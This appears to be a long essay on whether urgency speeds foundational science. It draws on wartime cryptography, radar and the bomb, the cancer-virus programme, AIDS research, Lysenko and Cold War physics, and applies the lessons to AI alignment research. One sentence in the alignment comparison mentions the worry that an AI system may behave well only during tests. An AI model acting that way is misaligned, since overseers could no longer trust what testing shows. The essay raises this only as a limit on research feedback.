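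In *Preface to Claude Shannon's A Mathematical Theory of Cryptography*, Diffie (2015), one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, concludes that Shannon's work on cryptography came before his information theory. He points out that the 1945 report contains much of the 1948 paper, and that the report's early pages develop the concepts of information theory to support the work on codes. Kline (2004), in *What Is Information Theory a Theory Of?*, is closer to Diffie's view than to Shannon's own, and writes that Shannon developed the theory while working mainly on cryptography.

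Shannon told Price the reverse, that he had started with information theory and used cryptography "as a way of legitimatizing the work". He said he put so much of the theory into the 1945 report because he was not ready to write it up properly, whereas for cryptography he could write up anything in any shape.

If Diffie is right, a military need produced one of the century's most important theories. The 1939 letter and the Princeton fellowship count against the strong version of his claim, because both predate Shannon's work on cryptography. The 1945 report shows which ideas Shannon wrote down first, but he may have thought of them in a different order. His recollections were about forty years old, though, and he conceded to Price that working on codes had led him back to the good parts of information theory. He also told Price he had "no idea" whether he would have found a certain kind of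 diagram in the theory without cryptography.

The war also slowed Shannon's work. Guizzo reports that he worked on the theory at night and at home because it "was not considered first priority work". He was still settling mathematical details in the spring of 1948. He blamed the delay in publishing on the war and on laziness.

So the war gave Shannon related problems and an occasion to write, but left him less time for his own question. Bell Labs helped by letting its mathematicians pursue exploratory research that no engineering department had ordered. Shannon said he was "very seldom interested in applications" and cared more about whether a problem was elegant. His case is better evidence for giving curious people some freedom inside a practical organisation than for the benefits of urgency.

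### Radar and the hydrogen atom

Wartime radar work helped basic physics only after the war. The MIT Radiation Laboratory, founded in 1940, led American research on microwave radar, which used radio waves a few centimetres long. The theoretical physicist Willis Lamb joined a separate Radiation Laboratory at Columbia, which worked on sources of even shorter waves. *Willis E. Lamb, Jr* (Cohen, Scully and Scully, 2009) recounts that J. Robert Oppenheimer, Lamb's former thesis adviser, had invited him to work on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos, but Lamb chose radar.

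Lamb knew of an unsettled question about hydrogen. According to Paul Dirac's 1928 theory of the electron, two of the atom's excited states, $2S_{1/2}$ and $2P_{1/2}$, have exactly the same energy. Some measurements in the 1930s disagreed, and in 1938 Simon Pasternack showed that a slightly higher energy for $2S_{1/2}$ would explain them. But the atoms' motion blurred the light they emitted by almost four times the suspected gap. In 1940 another group attributed the discrepancy to impurities. Lamb and Retherford (1950), in *Fine Structure of the Hydrogen Atom. Part I*, recall that theorists "rather eagerly hailed" this result, since they had failed to explain the gap.

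Radio waves offered a more direct way to measure it. Two German physicists had tried them between 1932 and 1935, but their spark-gap sources were extremely weak and their results conflicted. After the war, Lamb read about these attempts and wondered whether radar equipment could do better. Repeating the German method looked unpromising even with the new equipment, so he and his student Robert Retherford designed another, which they describe in *Fine Structure of the Hydrogen Atom by a Microwave Method* (Lamb and Retherford, 1947):

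1. Heat hydrogen in a tungsten oven, which splits the molecules into atoms, and let a beam of atoms escape.
2. Bombard the beam with electrons. About one atom in a hundred million enters the $2S_{1/2}$ state, which is unusually long-lived.
3. Let the beam strike a metal target. The excited atoms knock electrons out of the metal, and these produce a measurable current.
4. Shine microwaves of a fixed frequency on the beam while varying a magnetic field, which shifts the energy levels. When the microwaves match the gap between levels, atoms jump to a short-lived $P$ state, lose their energy before reaching the target, and the current drops.

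The drops came at field strengths which implied that $2S_{1/2}$ was about 1,000 megahertz higher than $2P_{1/2}$, where Dirac's theory predicted no difference. Physicists discussed the result at a conference on Shelter Island, New York, in June 1947. In the 1930s, theorists had calculated how an electron interacts with its own electromagnetic field and obtained an infinite shift. Hans Bethe now subtracted the infinities, following a suggestion by Hendrik Kramers, and got an answer close to the measurement. Other physicists extended his calculation into a full relativistic treatment, and the experiment became a main stimulus for modern quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and electrons interact.

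Lamb and Retherford credited "great wartime advances in microwave techniques". The Nobel committee's Ivar Waller made the same point in his *Award ceremony speech* (1955). He added that Polykarp Kusch, another physicist with wartime radar experience, had independently discovered a related effect in the same laboratory and the same year as Lamb and Retherford's discovery.

However, nobody had developed microwave radar to test Dirac's theory, and Lamb did the test without a military deadline. He needed peacetime to apply the equipment and skills he had gained in the war to a question from his earlier research. Such a delayed benefit is of little use to someone who needs the understanding before the emergency ends.

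The war may even have delayed the discovery, because many of the physicists who could have followed up Pasternack's suggestion had other work to do. In 1947, Luigi Giulotto's ordinary optical measurements again pointed to a discrepancy, as Lamb and Retherford mention. A year later Heinrich Kuhn and George Series, who cooled their hydrogen to reduce the blurring, measured a gap of $0.043\pm0.006\ \text{cm}^{-1}$, against about $0.033\ \text{cm}^{-1}$ from the microwaves. They already knew what Lamb had found, which may have made the gap easier to see. Still, physicists would probably have established the shift without radar, though less precisely and perhaps with less effect on the theorists.

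### The atomic bomb

Physicists understood most of the nuclear science behind the atomic bomb before Los Alamos opened in 1943. They knew that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus and release more neutrons, and in December 1942 Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago had produced a controlled chain reaction. Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, later wrote that the decisive physics had come "straight out of our laboratories and our journals" (quoted in TIME's *Expiation*).

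Oppenheimer told Congress in 1945 that what happened during the war "was not science" but a "frantic and rather ruthless exploitation of the known", as TIME reports in *Terribly More Terrible*. That November, in a speech published as *Farewell, Los Alamos* (2023), he told his former staff that the bomb had involved no revolutionary ideas and that he did not feel any of them had learned very much from the work "in a deep sense".

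The wartime deadline at Los Alamos produced lasting knowledge, though more about calculation than about the nucleus. To set off a plutonium bomb, the staff had to compress the metal with explosives, which meant predicting how shock waves would move through it. Nobody could solve the equations exactly, so the staff broke them into long series of small arithmetical steps and ran these on punched-card machines. Soon after the war, Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann, who had both worked on the bomb, developed the Monte Carlo method for a related problem, the paths of neutrons through matter. The method estimates an answer by simulating many random cases, and scientists in most fields now use it.

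Oppenheimer, like Bush, was arguing for scientific freedom after the war, which gave him a reason to play down what science had achieved under military control. He told Congress that total control should not be the pattern for the future, and that physics depended on scientists being able to gossip. His claim that the bomb used existing knowledge is still plausible, since the dates of the main nuclear discoveries support it. It is much harder to say what the project postponed, because Los Alamos and the radar laboratories employed a large share of the best physicists in America, and we do not know what they would otherwise have discovered.

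In the November speech, Oppenheimer listed the motives people had given for joining. Fear that the enemy would get the bomb first was very strong at the start but "wore off a little" when it became clear that the war would be won anyway. Others were curious or wanted adventure. He thought the underlying reason was that a scientist "cannot stop such a thing", because scientists believe it is good to find out how the world works.

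Oppenheimer said something similar in 1954, at a hearing about his security clearance. In late 1949 he had chaired a government committee that advised against an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. By early 1951 physicists had found a much better design. He testified that when you see something "technically sweet" you go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after you have succeeded (*In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, ed. Polenberg, 2002). He said he could not imagine the committee's report having the same tone if its members had known in 1949 what they learned later.

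A change of mind was partly reasonable, because there was much less reason to doubt that the weapon would work. But if he was right about how scientists behave, an elegant design also made them put off asking whether they should build it. Curiosity, which critics of urgency sometimes credit with keeping research honest, seems here to have made a moral question easier to ignore, though there is no sign that it led to bad physics. The comparable risk in alignment is that a theorist becomes absorbed in a beautiful problem and doesn't ask whether the solution would make AI safer or mainly help someone build a more powerful system.

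### Conditions for success, and which of them alignment has

Another of Wald's wartime problems suggests some caution about these stories. The military recorded where returning aircraft had bullet holes and was inclined to armour the parts with the most. Wald assumed that enemy fire hit all parts of a plane evenly. If returning planes had few holes in some part, the planes hit there had probably not come back, so that was the part to protect. His memoranda on this were not published until 1980.

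Accounts of wartime science also cover mainly the work that lasted. The Statistical Research Group carried out hundreds of analyses, on subjects from rocket fuel to clothing, but statisticians remember only a handful. The cases can show how urgency helps theory, but not how often it does. Long-run statistics on wartime funding are less exposed to this problem because they cover whole fields.

In the successful cases, the researchers were very able and could draw on well-developed theory, and most of them had some freedom in how they worked. Wald and the bomb's designers also had a precise question and could soon tell whether an answer was right. Lamb got his precise question from prewar physics, and Shannon had to formulate his own. These conditions seem to make people more likely to solve the problem in front of them, but not necessarily to make a deep discovery. Los Alamos had all of them,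 and by its director's account nobody there learned much about nature.

Alignment has many able researchers, and many of them choose their own problems. Urgency has also brought more people into the field, as the war did in statistics. A statistician writing for the Institute of Mathematical Statistics thinks many of those who entered the field during the war would probably never have become statisticians without it. George Box, one of the best known, started because the army gave him statistical work when he was a soldier working on chemical defence.

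Some alignment work gets quick feedback. Researchers can change how a model is trained and test the result within days or weeks, and mathematicians can check a proof. Neither method resolves the sceptics' worry that a system may behave well only during tests. The Navy, by contrast, could test its shells by firing the actual ones it meant to use.

Some of alignment's questions are precise, such as how to get round the Löbian obstacle, and someone could solve one as suddenly as Wald solved his. But Wald also had an accepted definition of a good test, and he knew that a better test would save ammunition. Researchers in agent foundations have no accepted definition of justified trust between an agent and its successor, and they are not sure that a solution for idealised agents would apply to the systems that companies build. Much of foundational alignment theory still involves finding the right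 question, and none of these wartime projects shows that a deadline speeds that up.

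## Campaigns against cancer, AIDS and hunger

Campaigns against disease and hunger are a closer match for alignment than the wartime projects, because they have often lacked the solid theory and clear question that the wartime projects mostly started with. People were dying, the public wanted results, and the experts disagreed about the basic facts.

### A vaccine against viruses nobody had found

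By the early 1960s, researchers knew that viruses cause some cancers in chickens and mice, but had not shown that any virus causes cancer in people. A charity's campaign had produced a polio vaccine sooner than most experts expected, and doctors were reporting clusters of childhood leukaemia that looked like outbreaks of an infection. If leukaemia was infectious, researchers had reason to hope that a vaccine might prevent it too.

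In 1964 the US National Cancer Institute (NCI) set up what became the Special Virus Cancer Program. Scheffler's *A Contagious Cause* (2019), the main history of the programme, puts its cost over fifteen years at more than $6.5 billion in 2017 money, more than the Human Genome Project cost. Scheffler searched the scientific literature and congressional testimony for the discovery that had justified the programme, and told the Cancer History Project that he couldn't find one. He found an argument from urgency instead. Carl Baker, one of the programme's planners and later head of the NCI, liked to tell meetings how many people had died of cancer in the past few minutes. He argued that with so many people dying, the institute could not wait for scientists to agree that human cancer viruses existed.

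In an oral history published by The Cancer Letter, Baker recalled that the NCI's director told him and a colleague to produce a plan for spending $10 million that Congress had already approved. Using methods borrowed from the defence industry, they divided the work, from finding a virus to manufacturing a vaccine, into parts and assigned teams to many of them at once.

The NCI paid these teams through contracts, under which officials decide what they want done and who should do it. Contracts are faster and give officials more control than grants, for which researchers propose projects and outside scientists judge them.

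Many biologists hated the arrangement, and in 1973 the NCI's advisory board asked the geneticist Norton Zinder to lead a review. The Cancer Letter's *Zinder Report Asks VCP To Switch Most Research To Grants*, from March 1974, summarises his committee's findings. In one year the programme had distributed $42 million through only 131 contracts. Until the previous June, contractors had often sat on the committees that reviewed their own contracts, and renewal was almost automatic. The committee wrote that the programme seemed to have become "an end in itself" as its targets became vaguer and its budget grew.

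But Zinder's committee thought that viruses probably caused some human cancers and that the NCI was spending the right amount on studying them. It wanted to end every existing contract within three years and make the holders compete with everyone else. Howard Skipper, a chemotherapy expert who helped oversee the response, complained that the committee had spent no time examining the programme's scientific progress. He had a point, and Zinder was not neutral. Scheffler found a private note in which Zinder hoped to cut back contracts while keeping the money for cancer research under scientists' control.

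Contract funding did not fall until several years after the report, and the NCI closed the programme in 1978 without having identified a human cancer virus.

The planners guessed correctly that viruses cause some human cancers, but they were wrong about how many and about which viruses to look for. Researchers have since shown that hepatitis B virus causes liver cancer and that papillomaviruses cause cervical cancer, and vaccines now exist against both viruses. But the evidence came mainly from people outside the programme, and neither virus is a retrovirus, the type the programme had concentrated on since 1970. Robert Gallo, whom the programme had supported, did find a human retrovirus that causes a rare leukaemia, but his group published the finding in 1980, after the programme had closed.

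### What the programme paid for

Defenders of the programme point to what biologists learned while it was running. Some of that belongs to other funders.

The first big discovery was reverse transcriptase, in 1970. Biologists had usually assumed that genetic information passes from DNA to RNA and not back. Howard Temin had spent much of the 1960s arguing, with little support, that certain tumour viruses with RNA genes must copy them into the DNA of the cells they infect. He and David Baltimore then independently found the enzyme that does the copying. Viruses that copy their genes this way are now called retroviruses.

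Baltimore (1970) credits grants from the US Public Health Service and the American Cancer Society, not a programme contract. But he also thanks three people for supplying mouse leukaemia virus, and one of them, Frank Rauscher, had worked on the NCI's leukaemia virus programme. In *An Administrative History of the National Cancer Institute's Viruses and Cancer Programs*, Baker considered shared supplies the programme's best achievement. Before it started, many laboratories worked with contaminated or mislabelled cells. Even Zinder's committee wanted to keep the supply service, though it complained that good scientists outside the programme could not always use it.

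The programme has a stronger claim to the second discovery. In 1971 Michael Bishop and a colleague in San Francisco asked it to support their work on Rous sarcoma virus, a retrovirus that causes tumours in chickens. Bishop recalled getting the money in a month, where a grant would have taken six or twelve. The contract was worth $77,000 a year and at first made up 85% of the group's outside funding for this virus. Bishop and Harold Varmus wanted to know whether the virus's cancer-causing gene, called *src*, ended up in the DNA of infected cells. Their group made a probe for it:

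1. Take the normal virus and a mutant that lacks *src*.
2. Use reverse transcriptase to copy the normal virus's RNA into radioactive DNA.
3. Mix this DNA with RNA from the mutant. Matching stretches pair up, so only the DNA for *src* stays single.
4. Separate out the single DNA and mix it with DNA from a cell. If the cell contains a similar gene, the probe sticks to it.

In October 1974, Dominique Stehelin, a visiting French scientist, tried the probe on uninfected chicken cells as a routine check. He expected no match, but the probe detected *src*. Later tests found a similar gene in other birds. The match was weaker in the emu than in the quail, which is more closely related to the chicken. This suggested that birds had carried the gene for millions of years and that the virus had picked it up from a chicken. So normal cells contain genes that can cause cancer when altered. The group published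 in 1976, and Bishop and Varmus won a Nobel Prize in 1989.

Programme contracts also paid for the collection of mutant viruses, most of the laboratory's supplies and some of its collaborators. *State planning, cancer vaccine infrastructure, and the origins of the oncogene theory* (Scheffler and Aviles, 2022) concludes that the programme contributed directly to overturning its own basic assumption. The evidence for that is good, but it is less clear that the discovery needed the programme. Many of Bishop's remarks about the contracts' importance come from his applications for more money. Reverse transcriptase would also have attracted molecular biologists to these viruses without the programme, though probably fewer of them and later.

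It is also doubtful how much credit the planning deserves. Officials had trouble recruiting managers who understood molecular biology, and an internal review found that the contracts were very vague about what researchers had to report. One contractor said he never felt that the programme had tried to direct his research. *Steve Oroszlan*, a memoir of a virologist whose group the programme supported, describes a survey of cancer patients for adenoviruses. The survey found nothing, so the group moved on to retroviruses. A programme leader supported the group even when its work lay outside his own interests. Fear of cancer raised the money, but researchers often had as much freedom in using it as they would have had with a grant.

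Critics thought cancer funding harmed other research. The biochemist Arthur Kornberg warned that well-funded cancer work was drawing students and whole institutions away from better science. Nobody has worked out what those people would otherwise have found.

Preventing cancer did not always depend on this kind of understanding either. In 1978 Baltimore told Baruch Blumberg, who had discovered the hepatitis B virus, that nobody could fully develop a vaccine without knowing how the virus caused cancer. Blumberg replied that people in public health had often prevented diseases without knowing their mechanism. He was right, and American regulators licensed a hepatitis B vaccine in 1981. Temin himself told his Nobel audience that anyone worried about cancer rates should fight smoking before studying viruses. A researcher working on the foundations of AI alignment has to consider that a measure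 nobody fully understands might also work well enough, although Blumberg could check his vaccine by counting infections.

### AIDS and the two-year vaccine

Doctors first reported AIDS in 1981, three years after the programme closed. The cause was a retrovirus, now called HIV, and the people best prepared to find it had been looking for cancer viruses. Luc Montagnier's group in Paris isolated it in 1983. In 1984 Gallo's group published strong evidence that it caused the disease. An NCI laboratory grew the virus in bulk, and blood banks had a test within a year. The first effective drug, AZT, which blocks reverse transcriptase, also came from cancer research. A chemist had made it in 1964 as a cancer treatment, but it failed.

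This old research proved remarkably useful, partly by luck. If a different kind of virus had caused AIDS, the thousands of hours spent studying chicken tumours would have helped much less.

At a press conference on 23 April 1984, Margaret Heckler, the US health secretary, announced that a vaccine should be "ready for testing in approximately two years", MIT Technology Review reports. *Background on AIDS Virus* (1984), an official paper issued that day and now in the records of Britain's Infected Blood Inquiry, gives the same estimate. Heckler later said she had got the figure from Gallo, according to an interview quoted in a student project for National History Day. The forecast for testing was not far off, because the first American trial of a candidate vaccine began in 1987. But no candidate has protected people well enough for regulators to license it.

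In Scientific American's *AIDS in 1988*, Gallo and Montagnier described two years of very fast progress up to mid-1984 and slower progress after that. The fast progress came on questions that retrovirologists already knew how to answer. The remaining questions were how HIV destroys the immune system over many years and why the body fails to stop it.

By the early 1990s some scientists blamed the slowdown on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder. They complained that it had narrowed its AIDS research to HIV too early and neglected the wider study of immunity, as The Scientist reported in *AIDS Research Progress Stymied By Narrow Focus, Critics Charge*. Bernard Fields, a virologist at Harvard, argued in *AIDS: time to turn to basic science* (*Nature*, May 1994) that success against the epidemic was as likely to come from unrelated research as from programmes aimed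 at AIDS. The Los Angeles Times took up his argument in an editorial, *New Approach in War on a Tenacious Plague*, and regretted the time lost on "narrow hunches for an easy cure".

Fields had a professional interest in basic virology, but some of the people with most at stake agreed with him. Treatment Action Group's *Basic Research on HIV Infection*, a 1993 report by AIDS activists, calls basic research the "final frontier" for activism, because without it the search for treatments would get no closer to a cure. Many of these activists were infected or had watched friends die. Their urgency led them to conclude that scientists needed to understand more.

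### Measuring how fast the virus multiplies

The next advance came in January 1995, eight months after Fields's article. Two groups, led by David Ho and George Shaw, published papers in *Nature* showing that HIV remains active during the years when an infected person still feels well. This period can last ten years, and many researchers had supposed that the virus was fairly inactive for most of it.

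Both gave patients experimental drugs that stop HIV from infecting new cells, then measured the virus in their blood every few days. Let $V$ be the amount of virus, $P$ the amount the body produces each day and $c$ the rate at which the body clears it. Then

$$\frac{dV}{dt}=P-cV.$$

In an untreated patient $V$ stays roughly level for long periods, so $P=cV$. The level alone doesn't show whether production and clearance are both very slow or both very fast. But if a drug suddenly stops production, $V$ falls as $e^{-ct}$, and the rate of decline gives $c$. Both groups found that the virus halved about every two days, which makes $c$ about 0.35 per day. The body had therefore been destroying and replacing roughly 30% of the virus daily. Infected cells go on releasing virus for a while after treatment starts, so the true rate was higher. In 1996 Ho and the mathematician Alan Perelson estimated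 that a typical patient makes about ten billion virus particles a day.

This explained why single drugs kept failing. HIV makes frequent copying errors, and some of them protect it against a drug. In some of Shaw's patients, resistant virus had replaced almost all of the original within two weeks. Suppose, for illustration, that one new infection in 100,000 produces a virus resistant to a given drug, that 100 million cells become infected each day, and that resistance to different drugs arises independently. Resistance to one drug then appears a thousand times a day, even before treatment. A virus resistant to two drugs appears about once in a hundred days, and one resistant to three about once in ten million days. Resistance to three drugs taken together would therefore be very unlikely to arise, provided the drugs suppressed the virus well enough to prevent it from acquiring the mutations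 one at a time.

Combination therapy predated these papers. Doctors already treated tuberculosis with several drugs for a similar reason, and trials had been comparing two HIV drugs with one for years. Pharmaceutical companies had been developing protease inhibitors, which block another of the virus's enzymes, since the late 1980s. Oroszlan's group, which had turned to retroviruses after its failed survey, did some of the early research on this family of enzymes. Activists had pushed regulators to approve drugs for fatal diseases more quickly, and in March 1996 regulators approved the protease inhibitor indinavir after only about six weeks of review. The measurements gave doctors a reason to use three drugs at once and a way to see within weeks whether the drugs were working. In 1997 the American death rate from HIV fell by almost half.

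AIDS activists disagreed about speed. In 1994 Treatment Action Group opposed fast approval of another protease inhibitor, saquinavir, because its members wanted a large trial to show whether the drug kept people alive. Other activists were furious with them.

The 1995 result counts both for and against Fields's argument. It came from research aimed at AIDS and depended on drugs that companies had designed to attack HIV. But Ho and Shaw used the drugs to answer a basic question about the disease, which makes the work a good example of use-inspired basic research. Fields's argument holds up better for vaccines, since researchers still do not know how to make the immune system reliably protect people against HIV.

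### Lysenko and Soviet agriculture

Hunger was even more pressing in the Soviet Union, where millions of people died in the famine of 1932 and 1933, after the government forced farmers into collectives. In 1931 the government had already called on breeders to produce new and better crop varieties in about four years instead of the usual ten or twelve.

The same wish for better harvests had at first helped genetics. In the 1920s the state paid for a large plant institute under Nikolai Vavilov, whose expeditions collected seeds from around the world. Vavilov believed that genetics would transform farming, but breeding from his collection took many seasons of crossing and testing. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist with little scientific training, promised a new wheat in two and a half years.

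Lysenko was known for vernalisation, the soaking and chilling of seeds before sowing so that the plants would mature earlier. The effect is real, and other scientists had described it before him. But he claimed that vernalisation greatly increased harvests, and later that such treatment could change a plant's heredity. Much of his evidence came from questionnaires filled in by collective farms, whose managers had every reason to report success. In 1936 the breeder Petr Konstantinov and two colleagues published results from several years of proper trials, which showed almost no average gain in yield.

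That should have settled the matter, but Lysenko had political support and his critics were in danger. The police arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943. After another famine in 1946 and 1947, Lysenko promised Stalin enormous harvests from a branched form of wheat, but the wheat did not produce them. In August 1948 he told a meeting of the agricultural academy that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report condemning genetics. Stalin had edited the text himself. Universities then dismissed geneticists and stopped teaching the subject, and Lysenko kept much of his power until 1965.

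The historian David Joravsky argued in *The Lysenko Affair* (1970) that officials backed Lysenko mainly because of the crisis on the farms. Lysenko's supporters called genetics bourgeois and liked the idea that a new environment could remake living things, but in Joravsky's view this philosophy served largely to justify the officials' support. If he is right, urgency helped Lysenko to rise. Officials who need a crop in four years will prefer the man who offers one in two and a half to the man who says ten, and they can make that mistake without any terror. Such a deadline selects for people who are overconfident or willing to lie.

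Urgency does much less to explain why Lysenko lasted. A government that badly needs food has a strong reason to drop a method that doesn't produce any. Soviet leaders did not hear, or did not accept, that Lysenko's methods were failing, because people who reported it could lose their jobs or their lives.

American-funded wheat breeding in Mexico had a similar goal without the terror. From 1945 Norman Borlaug, who was also driven by fear of hunger, grew two generations a year by moving seed between two distant regions. His superior objected, and the textbook view was that seed needed to rest between crops, but Borlaug turned out to be right. His method saved years, and because the plants had to survive at both sites, it also produced wheat that could grow at many latitudes. He too had promised to go faster than the experts thought possible, but in his case anyone could see how the wheat did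 in the field and say so.

### Challenging a theory and moving the money

In the American campaigns, people could attack the leading theory without fear of prison, but their criticism did not always change much. Zinder's criticisms appeared in the press before the advisory board received them, and the programme still ran for another four years. AIDS researchers responded faster. In June 1994, a month after Fields's article, the NIH declined to pay for large trials of the two leading vaccine candidates because the early results were weak. A company later tested one of them anyway, and the vaccine failed. In 1996 a panel led by the biologist Arnold Levine advised the NIH to put more of its AIDS money into projects that researchers had proposed themselves.

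Open challenge can also do harm in an emergency. Peter Duesberg, a virologist who had helped identify *src*, spent years denying that HIV causes AIDS. Most scientists examined his argument and rejected it, but South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, took it seriously, and his government delayed treatment. Researchers at Harvard later estimated that the delay led to more than 330,000 deaths. As in Lysenko's case, most of the harm came from a government acting on a bad theory after specialists had shown what was wrong with it.

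Alignment researchers can criticise each other freely, so for them the Soviet case is mostly a warning about funders and governments that reward whoever promises the quickest solution. The cancer programme is a closer comparison, because researchers looking for cancer viruses had no quick way to test their ideas. After 1995, AIDS researchers could test an idea about treatment by measuring the virus in a patient's blood, and a bad idea failed within weeks. When a search for a cancer virus found nothing, the virus might not exist, or the researchers might have used the wrong method or stopped too soon, so for fourteen years they could always argue for looking a bit longer. An agent foundations programme that has not yet produced a usable theory is in much the same position, and so is a prosaic method that has worked only on systems too weak to be dangerous.

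## Cold War funding and the questions physics and oceanography left aside

Distortion is harder to notice in a successful field than in a failing one, because a search for a virus that finds nothing, for example, eventually attracts critics. American physics did well for about 25 years after the Second World War. Physicists built ever larger accelerators, often found new particles, and trained new colleagues faster than any other discipline did. Meanwhile, most of them stopped discussing the meaning of quantum mechanics, their most successful theory, although nobody had settled the question.

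### Forman, Kevles and the military's money

In *Behind quantum electronics* (1987), the historian Paul Forman argued that military money had turned American physics towards technique and application. He based part of his case on funding figures, which David Kaiser reproduces in the slides for his lecture course *Physics in the 20th Century* (2020). Military agencies supplied 96% of the funds for academic physics research in 1949 and 98% in 1954. Both percentages include money from the Atomic Energy Commission, a nominally civilian agency that ran the nuclear weapons complex. Spending on basic physics had grown 25-fold in about fifteen years, and the military share rose even after Congress created the civilian National Science Foundation in 1950.

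Quantum electronics, the field in Forman's title, includes the maser, a device that amplifies microwaves. When a microwave of the right frequency strikes a molecule in a high-energy state, the molecule can give up its energy as a second wave in step with the first. If most molecules in a chamber are in the high-energy state, a weak signal grows. Albert Einstein had described the effect in 1917. Charles Townes, who had worked on radar during the war, saw how to use it in 1951, while in Washington for a meeting of a Navy committee on millimetre waves. The interview summary in the American Institute of Physics' *Charles Townes* lists the maser among the outcomes of his committee work. Forman thought physicists doing this kind of research were deceiving themselves about whom it served. In a line Kaiser quotes, he wrote that they "pretended a fundamental character to their work that it scarcely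 had".

Daniel Kevles, another historian, replied in 1990. In the working-paper version, *Cold war and hot physics*, he wrote that particle physics as well as electronics "flourished" under defence patronage, and that physics became more diverse. In the published article he also objected to the idea of distortion itself, because it implies that a true physics would have developed without the military, and there is no undistorted physics to compare the real one with.

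He was right that Forman lacked a clean baseline. In the 1930s, Ernest Lawrence raised some of the money for his cyclotrons, an early kind of particle accelerator, by promising medical benefits. The line between technique and fundamental physics is also blurred. Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson used a maser amplifier to detect the radiation left over from the Big Bang in 1964.

But a historian can study what funding changed without knowing what a pure physics would look like, by comparing the same subject before and after the money arrived, or in two departments under different pressures. We can't judge whether physicists dropped a particular question for a good reason from the growth of physics as a whole, or from Forman's totals, which show who paid but not what people did with the money. Kaiser makes that criticism of Forman, and his own research on how physicists taught quantum mechanics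 comes closer to supplying the missing comparison.

### Quantum mechanics as a set of techniques

Quantum mechanics describes a particle by a wave function, $\psi$, and $|\psi|^2$ gives the probability of finding the particle in each place. The equations do not specify what the particle is doing before it is measured, or why a measurement gives a single result out of many possible ones. Physicists call the study of these questions the foundations of quantum mechanics.

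American teachers took these puzzles seriously before the war. Kaiser (2020) writes in *Quantum Legacies* that J. Robert Oppenheimer, in his 1939 lectures at Berkeley, spent a good deal of time on what the wave function meant before reaching any practical calculation. Caltech students kept notebooks of their oral examination questions, and in the 1930s examiners asked them to discuss the nature of observation. In 1953 a student who had prepared from the old notebooks complained that his study of "paradoxes and queer logical points" had been useless, because the examiners had wanted standard calculations.

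American physics expanded rapidly after the Second World War. According to Kaiser (2012), in *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas*, American universities would have needed 18 years to double their annual output of physics PhDs at the pace of the 1930s. Between 1945 and 1951, output doubled every 1.7 years. The number of institutions awarding the degree rose from 52 in 1950 to 148 in 1970.

Some of this growth rested on a misleading statistic. In the 1950s officials and journalists repeated that the Soviet Union was training two to three times as many scientists and engineers as the United States. The ratio came from a careful report by Nicholas DeWitt, but the ratio counted degrees in engineering, agriculture and health and left out science and mathematics. DeWitt's tables showed the United States ahead by two to one in physics. The physicist Hans Bethe used the ratio in radio talks, though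 he pencilled a note in the margin asking where it had come from. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, Congress provided about a billion dollars for education in fields it considered important for defence.

Kaiser used unpublished notes from graduate courses of the 1950s to compare the share of each course spent on interpretation with the number of students enrolled. When a class was three times as large, that share was about a fifth as large. He warns against reading these numbers too precisely, but the individual courses differ sharply. At Duke, Lothar Nordheim had a dozen students, began with how quantum mechanics affects causality, and spent two further lectures on a single thought experiment. At Chicago, Enrico Fermi had a class several times larger and spent twice as long on one family of mathematical functions as on the uncertainty principle.

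Textbooks changed too. Leonard Schiff and David Bohm, both former students of Oppenheimer, published well-received textbooks in 1949 and 1951. Schiff introduced the Schrödinger equation, which governs how $\psi$ changes, on page 21, while Bohm spent several chapters on concepts before reaching it on page 191. Schiff's book became the standard, largely because its homework problems suited big classes. Politics may also have hurt Bohm's book, since he lost his post at Princeton after refusing to inform on colleagues to a congressional committee. But later authors followed Schiff. Between 1949 and 1979, American physicists published 33 textbooks for first-year graduate students, and only about a tenth of the 6,261 problems in them asked students to explain anything in words.

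These pressures affected research as well. In the early 1950s Berkeley declined to keep Roland Good, a young theorist who worked on abstruse questions in quantum field theory. His department head thought he was a productive researcher and a good teacher, and that it was too early to say whether his topic was important. But Berkeley had more than 200 graduate students, and the topic did not divide into problems that they could finish.

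Around 1970 the boom ended, and by 1980 the annual number of physics PhDs was 47% below its peak. Stanford's faculty had considered true-or-false examinations to save on marking, but in 1972, 40% of the university's examination problems included essay or discussion questions, nearly double the share in the previous decade. More than half of the problems in one 1976 textbook called for an essay.

### Bell's theorem

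While American teachers were skipping these questions, John Bell, a physicist from Belfast, used one of them to make a major discovery. He worked on accelerators and particle theory at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, and treated the foundations of quantum mechanics as a hobby. In 1952 he had read two papers in which Bohm gave every particle a definite position at all times and still reproduced the predictions of quantum mechanics. This surprised Bell, because most physicists believed that John von Neumann had proved such a theory impossible in 1932. During a year's leave in America in 1963 and 1964, Bell worked out what was wrong with the proof. The philosopher Grete Hermann had pointed out the same flaw in 1935, but almost nobody had noticed.

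Bohm's theory had an odd feature. Measuring one particle could instantly affect another one far away. Bell asked whether any theory of this kind could avoid that, and proved that none could if it was to agree with quantum mechanics. The argument is short. This version, which John Clauser and three colleagues published in 1969, is a little simpler than Bell's own:

1. A source sends one particle of a pair to the left and the other to the right. On each side an experimenter chooses one of two measurements, and each measurement gives $+1$ or $-1$.
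2. Suppose each particle carries instructions that fix its result for either measurement, whatever the experimenter on the other side chooses. Call the left particle's two results $A$ and $A'$, and the right particle's $B$ and $B'$.
3. Then

$$AB+AB'+A'B-A'B'=A(B+B')+A'(B-B')=\pm2,$$

because $B$ and $B'$ are either equal or opposite, so one bracket is zero and the other is $2$ or $-2$.

4. The average over many pairs must therefore lie between $-2$ and $2$. For suitable measurements, quantum mechanics predicts $2\sqrt2$, or about 2.83.

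So an experiment could decide a question that many physicists had dismissed as philosophy. Bell published the result in 1964 in a new journal that closed a few years later. Better-known journals charged fees, and he did not want to ask the American laboratories hosting him to pay them. Hardly anyone responded to the paper for about five years.

Clauser came across the paper as a graduate student. In 1969 he moved to Berkeley to do radio astronomy with Townes, the inventor of the maser, who let him spend part of his time on a test. In 1972 he and Stuart Freedman reported measurements on pairs of photons from calcium atoms. The results exceeded the limit and agreed with quantum mechanics. Even so, Clauser never got a permanent university post.

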